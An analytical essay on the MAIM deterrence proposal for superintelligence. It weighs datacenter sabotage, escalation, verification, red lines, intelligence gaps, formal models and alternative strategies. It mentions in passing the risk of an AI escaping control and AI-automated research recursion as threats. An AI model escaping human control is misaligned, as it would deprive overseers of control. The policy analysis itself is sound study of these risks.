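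Defenses stopped most of Iran's attacks. By May 6, Iran had launched 7,409 missiles and drones, of which 403 hit something, according to figures in Soliman's *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf's Grand AI Plans* (2026). Soliman concludes that defending AI datacenters is feasible. That may be true against Iran, but Hendrycks and colleagues had in mind hypersonic missiles, which they say no current defense can stop. A datacenter is also fragile enough that one small drone can do lasting damage.

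Soliman also argued in May that the strikes had failed to deter the Gulf states from building AI datacenters. But by October, the largest project, Stargate UAE, was reportedly under review.

None of the attackers was trying to stop a bid for superintelligence. Iran said it had targeted Amazon for supporting the US military, and Ukraine said it was responding to Russian attacks on Ukrainian datacenters. Both were already at war with the countries they meant to hurt. The attacks are good evidence that states can disable datacenters cheaply, but weak evidence about whether a state at peace would start a conflict to do so.

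### Keeping the standoff stable

Hendrycks and colleagues do not expect the standoff to stay stable without effort, and each of their measures addresses a way it could fail.

The most immediate danger is that the victim could mistake a cyberattack meant to delay an AI project for the start of a war, especially if it also cut power to a military base. If both sides know the escalation ladder in advance, the victim has a better chance of recognizing that an attack is limited. States also need effective options in the middle of the ladder. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if AI projects could resist cyberattacks and other sabotage, the deterrent would depend on ballistic missiles alone and become dangerously unstable.

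Building datacenters in remote places is meant to keep an attack from killing large numbers of civilians. The nuclear powers put missile silos far from cities for the same reason. But distance from cities is not enough if the datacenter's power supply is dangerous. The Sberbank datacenter that Ukraine hit is near the Balakovo nuclear power plant, which supplies its electricity. The plant reported no damage, but a stray drone might have caused a far worse disaster than the loss of a datacenter.

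Hendrycks and colleagues want states to agree not to fortify their large datacenters. The idea comes from the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defenses. A country with a good defense might think it could strike first and survive the response, so each side was safer if both stayed vulnerable. Similarly, even a rumor of a fortified datacenter could make rivals fear a bid for an AI monopoly and attack before the site was finished.

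This measure has become harder to argue for since March 2026. Soliman recommends air defenses, stronger buildings and spreading datacenters over many sites, which is sensible advice for a country within range of Iranian drones. But a country preparing a bid for an AI monopoly would take the same steps. An agreement would need to allow protection against drones and terrorists while prohibiting protection against a major power, and it is not obvious how to separate the two.

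Inspections are meant to prevent attacks on datacenters that only run ordinary services. They are modeled on the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries let each other's unarmed aircraft fly over their territory to show that they are not hiding missile deployments. Aerial photographs are less useful for AI because a datacenter answering customers' questions can look the same from above as one training a dangerous model, so inspectors have to check what the chips are doing.

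A human inspector who examined the code and commands at an AI facility might learn valuable secrets, and few governments would allow that. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore propose that an AI do the inspection on site and report only whether the facility was complying with the countries' agreement. They call the idea speculative. Both countries would have to trust the same AI, but the host would worry that it might leak secrets, and the other country would worry that the host had tampered with it.

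The last measure, a joint off-switch, would let states stop a project together without attacking it. Hendrycks and colleagues mention it only briefly and do not explain who could use it. If the switch needed everyone's consent, a state determined to continue could refuse, but if any state could use it alone, a rival could shut down legitimate work.

Most of these measures need verification, and research on it is at an early stage. In September 2025, Hendrycks and Khoja described the work done on location checks and AI inspections since their paper as "early yet promising". A rival superpower might be able to get around location checks that are good enough against terrorists. Wildeford and Delaney expect agreements on advanced AI to be much harder to reach and verify than nuclear arms control agreements.

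Hendrycks and colleagues reject a moratorium partly because nobody could verify compliance, so progress on verification would make a moratorium more workable too. Inspectors who could tell a dangerous training run from an ordinary one could help enforce a moratorium as well as support deterrence. The remaining disagreement would be about which projects to forbid and how much force states should threaten to stop them.

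## Whether the deterrent would hold

Even with perfect inspections, states would have to agree on what the inspectors were looking for, and a rival would have to be willing to act on what they found. David Abecassis of MIRI drew seven conditions for successful deterrence from the general literature on the subject:

1. A state cannot take the unwanted action without crossing the red line.
2. Rivals can monitor the red line.
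3. Rivals can communicate it clearly.
4. The target believes that the deterring state is able to carry out its threat.
5. The target believes that the deterring state is willing to.
6. The threatened cost outweighs what the target could gain.
7. The target weighs costs and benefits when it decides.

Abecassis argued in April 2025 that MAIM, as Hendrycks and colleagues describe it, fails to meet several of these requirements. On the fourth, sabotage seems able to delay a project but may not be able to stop it. The other six depend more on what governments know and fear than on engineering.

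### Red lines

Superintelligence Strategy warns against "destabilizing AI projects" without defining them precisely. In a later post that Abecassis quotes, Hendrycks drew a red line at thousands of AIs doing fully automated AI research. He expected this process to take months, which would give rivals time to notice and disrupt it.

A state could approach this line in small steps, a tactic strategists call salami slicing. A developer might let AI write half of its code, then nearly all of it, then choose which experiments to run. None of these steps would obviously justify an attack. The line also comes very late, because a developer that had automated its research might already be close to a decisive weapon.

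Drawing the line earlier creates other problems. Abecassis points out that a model trained to be better at programming will probably be better at AI research too, so a rule against AI research ability would also catch ordinary commercial products. Developers cannot reliably predict how capable their next model will be, and they keep finding ways to improve models after training. He would draw the line much earlier still, at making advanced chips or gathering them in large datacenters, and accept the loss of some of AI's benefits.

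Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence does not need a precise line. American generals have indicated that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons. They have never said how destructive the attack would have to be, and no rival has tested the threshold. Courts likewise enforce duties of "reasonable" care without defining every case. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that a threat against something as vague as "AGI" would fail, but they expect governments to clarify a vague line by talking or by starting with mild sabotage.

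Deterrence is harder to apply to AI research than to attacks on a power grid, because two governments could disagree about whether an intelligence recursion had even begun. Everyone can tell when a cyberattack has blacked out a city, even if nobody knew in advance how large a blackout would bring retaliation.

Events at Anthropic in November 2026 show how hard it would be to judge whether a rival's AI progress had crossed a threshold. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, had access to the company's internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speedup probably came from AI's help with the research. Five days later, Anthropic announced in an amended securities filing that it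 had met the threshold for AI-accelerated progress in its own safety policy. The threshold covers expected as well as observed acceleration, and the company based its judgment on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed from current ones.

A doubling is far short of the tenfold speedup in Superintelligence Strategy, and AI was not yet doing the research alone, so Hendrycks's line did not seem to have been crossed. The acceleration was also slow enough for an outsider to measure, which supports his view that rivals would get some warning. But even with all its own data, Anthropic relied partly on a forecast to decide that it had crossed a threshold it had set itself. A foreign government would have to make a similar judgment with less information and then decide whether to attack.

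### What rivals can see

METR got its data because Anthropic cooperated. Even so, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up. Foreign spies would be looking for much the same evidence.

Jason Ross Arnold, in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), gives four reasons to expect states to miss or misread a rival's progress toward superintelligence. Chips and datacenters are easiest to count, but better algorithms can matter as much. DeepSeek-R1 surprised senior American officials in January 2025 partly because its Chinese developer had needed much less hardware than American companies. Progress may also come in bursts, faster than an intelligence agency can report it. Spies have to watch many laboratories, some of them with several sites. Espionage can itself raise tensions,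 because an agent who can tell how far a project has come may also be able to steal from it.

Arnold worries about both false alarms and missed threats. The United States might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud computing service and mistake this for a bid for superintelligence. Or it might miss a new model design and fail to act in time.

False alarms could be common even with good intelligence. Suppose 5 percent of large AI buildups are bids for monopoly, and an agency flags 90 percent of these but also flags 10 percent of the harmless ones. Of every 1,000 buildups, it would correctly flag 45 and wrongly flag 95, so about two-thirds of its alarms would be false. The agency could demand stronger evidence, but then it would miss more real bids. If both sides know this, each may fear that the other is about to attack by mistake. Arnold describes how that fear could push them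 to attack first.

Inspections would help, and Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to give states leverage to demand them. Abecassis considers this circular, because a state can credibly threaten to sabotage a rival for crossing a line only if it can monitor that line, and it needs the inspections to do so. He sees a way out in threatening things that have no clear link to dangerous AI, but the target would probably treat that as blackmail.

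A state could begin to deter a rival with only rough knowledge of its AI projects. It can already see large datacenters from space and spy on AI companies with lax security. It could use this knowledge to make a limited threat, gain some access to the rival's projects, and then define more precisely what would trigger a response. Hendrycks and Khoja describe deterrence developing this way, from spying to formal verification. However, the state would have to make its earliest threats when its information was worst.

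Superintelligence Strategy also argues that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs are dangers of any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. This is a good defense of its prediction that states will sabotage rival projects, since frightened states may attack whether or not anyone has written a doctrine. It is a weaker defense of the recommendation to make deterrence a policy, because a government that announces it will sabotage projects beyond a vague line gives its rival a new reason to hide them. The announcement could still make war less likely if the two sides can communicate well, but Washington and Beijing have little trust in each other.

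### Whether a rival would dare to attack

Hendrycks and Khoja use an American nuclear threat to defend ambiguity, but the same threat is a problem for their argument. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the 2018 US nuclear posture review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. If that ambiguous threat has protected the power grid, it might also protect American datacenters. China's leaders could then decide to risk American domination rather than nuclear war.

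The danger grows further up the escalation ladder. Delaney's *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* notes that China does not seem able to launch long-range missiles at the United States in a way that Americans would recognize as non-nuclear. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) had questioned the threat soon after Superintelligence Strategy was published, in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a commentary for the research organization RAND. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* later summarized their argument that neither country could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. A few very large datacenters would be easier to hit, but destroying them would still mean attacking a nuclear power's homeland.

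History gives little reason to expect attacks on a rival's AI projects. Israel did bomb an Iraqi reactor in 1981, when Iraq had no nuclear weapons, but the United States considered attacking China's nuclear program before its first test in 1964 and decided against it, and nobody attacked North Korea to stop its first test in 2006. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that norms change with the strategic situation, and that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. Superintelligence might also frighten governments more than another country's first atomic bomb did.

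War games give some support to this reply. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) reports that in Intelligence Rising, a game in which teams play governments and technology companies, governments that fall behind sometimes use military force to stop the leader from deploying radically transformative AI. But players do not risk real retaliation against their cities, so they may be more willing to use force than actual governments would be.

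China's leaders would also have to believe they were in danger. Mazarr finds that most reports on Chinese official thinking describe a gradual competition, in which spreading AI through the economy matters as much as having the best model. A text from Tsinghua CISS, a center for security studies in Beijing, warns that no major power wants to fall behind, but it emphasizes cross-border risks and calls for including AI safety in high-level talks with the United States. These views could change quickly if an American company began a recursion.

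For now, the lower steps of the ladder are much more believable than the upper ones. Governments already hack each other, and Hendrycks and Khoja note that military cyber units routinely prepare attacks on rivals' technology. The American response is harder to predict. According to *AI Security Priorities* (2026), no office in the US government is responsible for applying the government's experience of deterrence to threats against AI. China therefore has to guess which kinds of sabotage the United States would tolerate.

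### Whether the racing state would stop

A credible threat of sabotage might still fail to deter. Rehman and colleagues argue that a state that stops its AI program loses about as much as it would if a rival sabotaged the program, so it may as well continue and hope the attack fails. The threat also gives the state a reason to hurry, because reaching superintelligence first might let it block the attack.

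This argument is weaker if the threat covers only especially dangerous methods, such as a recursion, which is what Hendrycks and Khoja want. A state that avoided those methods could keep its datacenters and go on selling and using AI, while a state that attempted a recursion could lose the datacenters its economy had come to depend on. A state would then lose much less by stopping than by being sabotaged. This answer depends on how well a red line can separate a recursion from ordinary research.

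Hendrycks and Khoja also think the threat would be useful against a state determined to race whatever the consequences. The state would have to spend money and time protecting its project, which would slow its research. If it kept hardening its datacenters and refused to negotiate as the sabotage grew worse, its rivals would know its intentions were hostile and could consider stronger measures.

The delay is plausible, but hardening datacenters is poor evidence of a country's intentions, since any country under attack would protect them. A rival that took the hardening as proof of hostility could escalate against a country that was only defending itself.

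The seventh condition is that the target weighs costs and benefits. Abecassis does not require perfect rationality, and he thinks cautious leaders might avoid a project that was likely to fail even if the expected payoff favored it. But fear of a rival can push leaders toward risks they would normally refuse. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes RAND exercises in which participants who thought AGI would bring a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive American response, which would have required bypassing the government's usual procedures. A government acting this way might weigh costs less carefully as the stakes rose.

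### What formal models add

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the United States and China as players in a prisoner's dilemma. Both economies would grow fastest if the two countries cooperated, but each country does better by sabotaging the other, whatever the other does, so both do. Adding decisive new weapons, repeated rounds or preemptive strikes to the model makes the rivalry less stable. The model supports the prediction that states will sabotage each other, but gives little support to the idea that sabotage will keep the peace. Cooperation becomes possible once the model includes the growing risks of misuse and loss of control.

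Another RAND model, from *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), cannot test MAIM because it assumes that exactly one of two countries will develop AGI, which rules out successful deterrence. The paper finds that countries are more likely to speed up when the benefit of being first exceeds the perceived risk of haste.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) compares the AGI race with a nuclear standoff. Let π be the chance that a nuclear first strike destroys the enemy's arsenal, *V* the value of winning, *D* the damage from retaliation and *I* the cost of the attempt. Attacking pays only if

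π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I* > 0,

which means that *V* must be greater than (*I* + (1 − π)*D*)/π. If π is 0.1, *D* is 100 and *I* is 1, the prize has to be worth more than 910. More destructive weapons raise this threshold, and a state that waits is safe.

A state that waits in the AGI race faces domination if its rival succeeds and ruin if its rival loses control, so making the catastrophe worse does not make waiting more attractive. MAIM is meant to solve this problem by letting the waiting state act before its rival finishes building the AI.

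The standoff may also become less stable over time. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models an agreed pause in which each country deters cheating by threatening to resume development, not by sabotage. Deterrence depends on the response window, the time a country has to act on a secret advance. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so the longer the pause has lasted, the faster a cheater can catch up. In Gan's illustrative example, the leading country's window is fixed at 12 months, but the time its rival would need to catch up falls from 12 months at the start to 5.7 after two years. Closer monitoring can make up for the shorter warning, but after about 19 months it would cost more than cooperation was worth. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to about 32 months, while doubling it makes the agreement unworkable from the first day.

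A standoff under MAIM would have a similar weakness, because MAIM lets states keep building datacenters for ordinary AI. Each new datacenter would shorten the time between a decision to start a recursion and its result. A reader commenting on Delaney's article expected low-level sabotage to work for a few years and then fail as training became cheaper. If costs fell by two-thirds each year, a billion-dollar training run would cost about $4 million after five years, and a government could hide the hardware much more easily.

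### Putting a number on it

In December 2025, Delaney broke the prediction into three steps, with the United States as the racing state. He gave a 70 percent chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to disempower it almost completely. He gave a 60 percent chance that, if China did expect this, its attacks would delay American AI by at least six months, and a 60 percent chance that the United States would then back down. Multiplying the three gives about a 25 percent chance that all three steps happen.

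The first row below is his estimate, and the others are illustrative variations:

| Case | China fears disempowerment | Attacks cause the delay | US backs down | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delaney's estimate | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.25 |
| China's leaders doubt the danger | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.11 |
| US commits to retaliate | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.13 |
| US commits to retaliate and China hesitates | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.08 |

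Delaney calls the steps "largely independent", but they don't need to be for the multiplication to work, because each number is already conditional on the earlier steps having happened. Changing one number can still affect another, because, as Delaney notes, China's decision depends on the response it expects. If the United States promised severe retaliation, it would be less likely to back down, so China would be less likely to attack. The third row changes only the American number, so its result is too high.

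The United States might also foresee all this and never race. The deterrent would then have worked without any attack, but the second step, read literally, would be false, so 25 percent is too low in that respect. It is too high in another, because Hendrycks and Khoja hope to hold off dangerous projects for years, and six months is only about as long as the American lead over China in 2025.

Multiplying the same commenter's estimates of 90, 95 and 70 percent gives about 60 percent. But the 95 percent is the chance that China would try milder sabotage, whether or not it caused a six-month delay. The commenter suggested 20 percent for direct strikes, which lowers the product to about 13 percent.

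Delaney separately considers whether the standoff would be desirable, comparing a slower path, in which the United States and China share the future, with an American race that China does not resist. Suppose the slower path gives an 80 percent chance of making superintelligence safe and the race gives 50 percent, and that an American supporter values a shared future 70 percent as much as an American-led one. If a safe American-led future counts as 1 and nuclear war as 0, the slower path is worth 0.56 before allowing for war, and the race is worth 0.5. The supporter should therefore prefer the slower path only if its added risk of nuclear war is below about 11 percent. Someone who valued both futures equally would accept a risk of up to 37.5 percent.

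### Stability without threats of sabotage

Mazarr wants the United States and China to promise not to attack each other's AI projects. He expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps and to improve some fields long before others, so no single moment would give one country the chance to dominate. On this view, the more likely dangers are separate emergencies, such as an engineered pathogen or an AI that escapes control, and bombing a rival's datacenters would do little about most of them.

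Mazarr's alternative, which he calls Resilient Equilibrium, combines the promise with close intelligence on foreign AI and enough investment to avoid falling far behind. Its main element is resilience, which means spreading out and hardening AI facilities, improving cybersecurity, and preparing society to keep working through a disaster. He argues that this is closer to the logic of MAD than MAIM is, because it too relies on being able to survive an attack and retaliate.

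A promise of restraint alone would be hard to believe, because an aggressive state would make the same promise as a peaceful one. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) models a state that knows whether it would abuse a decisive advantage, and a rival that does not know and must decide whether to start a preventive war. Delaney suggests that the United States could build a rule into its AI against helping to overthrow foreign governments, though he doubts that the country would accept such a strict limit.

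Parts of Mazarr's plan can also conflict. He wants the United States to hide and disperse some of its AI facilities while learning as much as possible about China's. If China also hid and dispersed its facilities, each country would know less about the other's. Hendrycks and colleagues would count hardened datacenters as a warning sign, and they would be right if a recursion could produce a decisive lead within months. The dispute therefore depends heavily on how suddenly superintelligence would arrive, and a doubling in the pace of progress at one company is consistent with either view.

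*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes something similar but puts more weight on military defense. The United States would make its AI industry harder to disrupt and develop ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled weapons, so that it could avoid disaster whoever reached AGI first. The strategy does not aim to win the race or to slow it. It is easier to adopt than MAIM because it needs no agreed red line and no Chinese consent. But it would leave a reckless foreign project free to continue, and defenses against a rival's weapons might be useless against an AI that the rival could not control.
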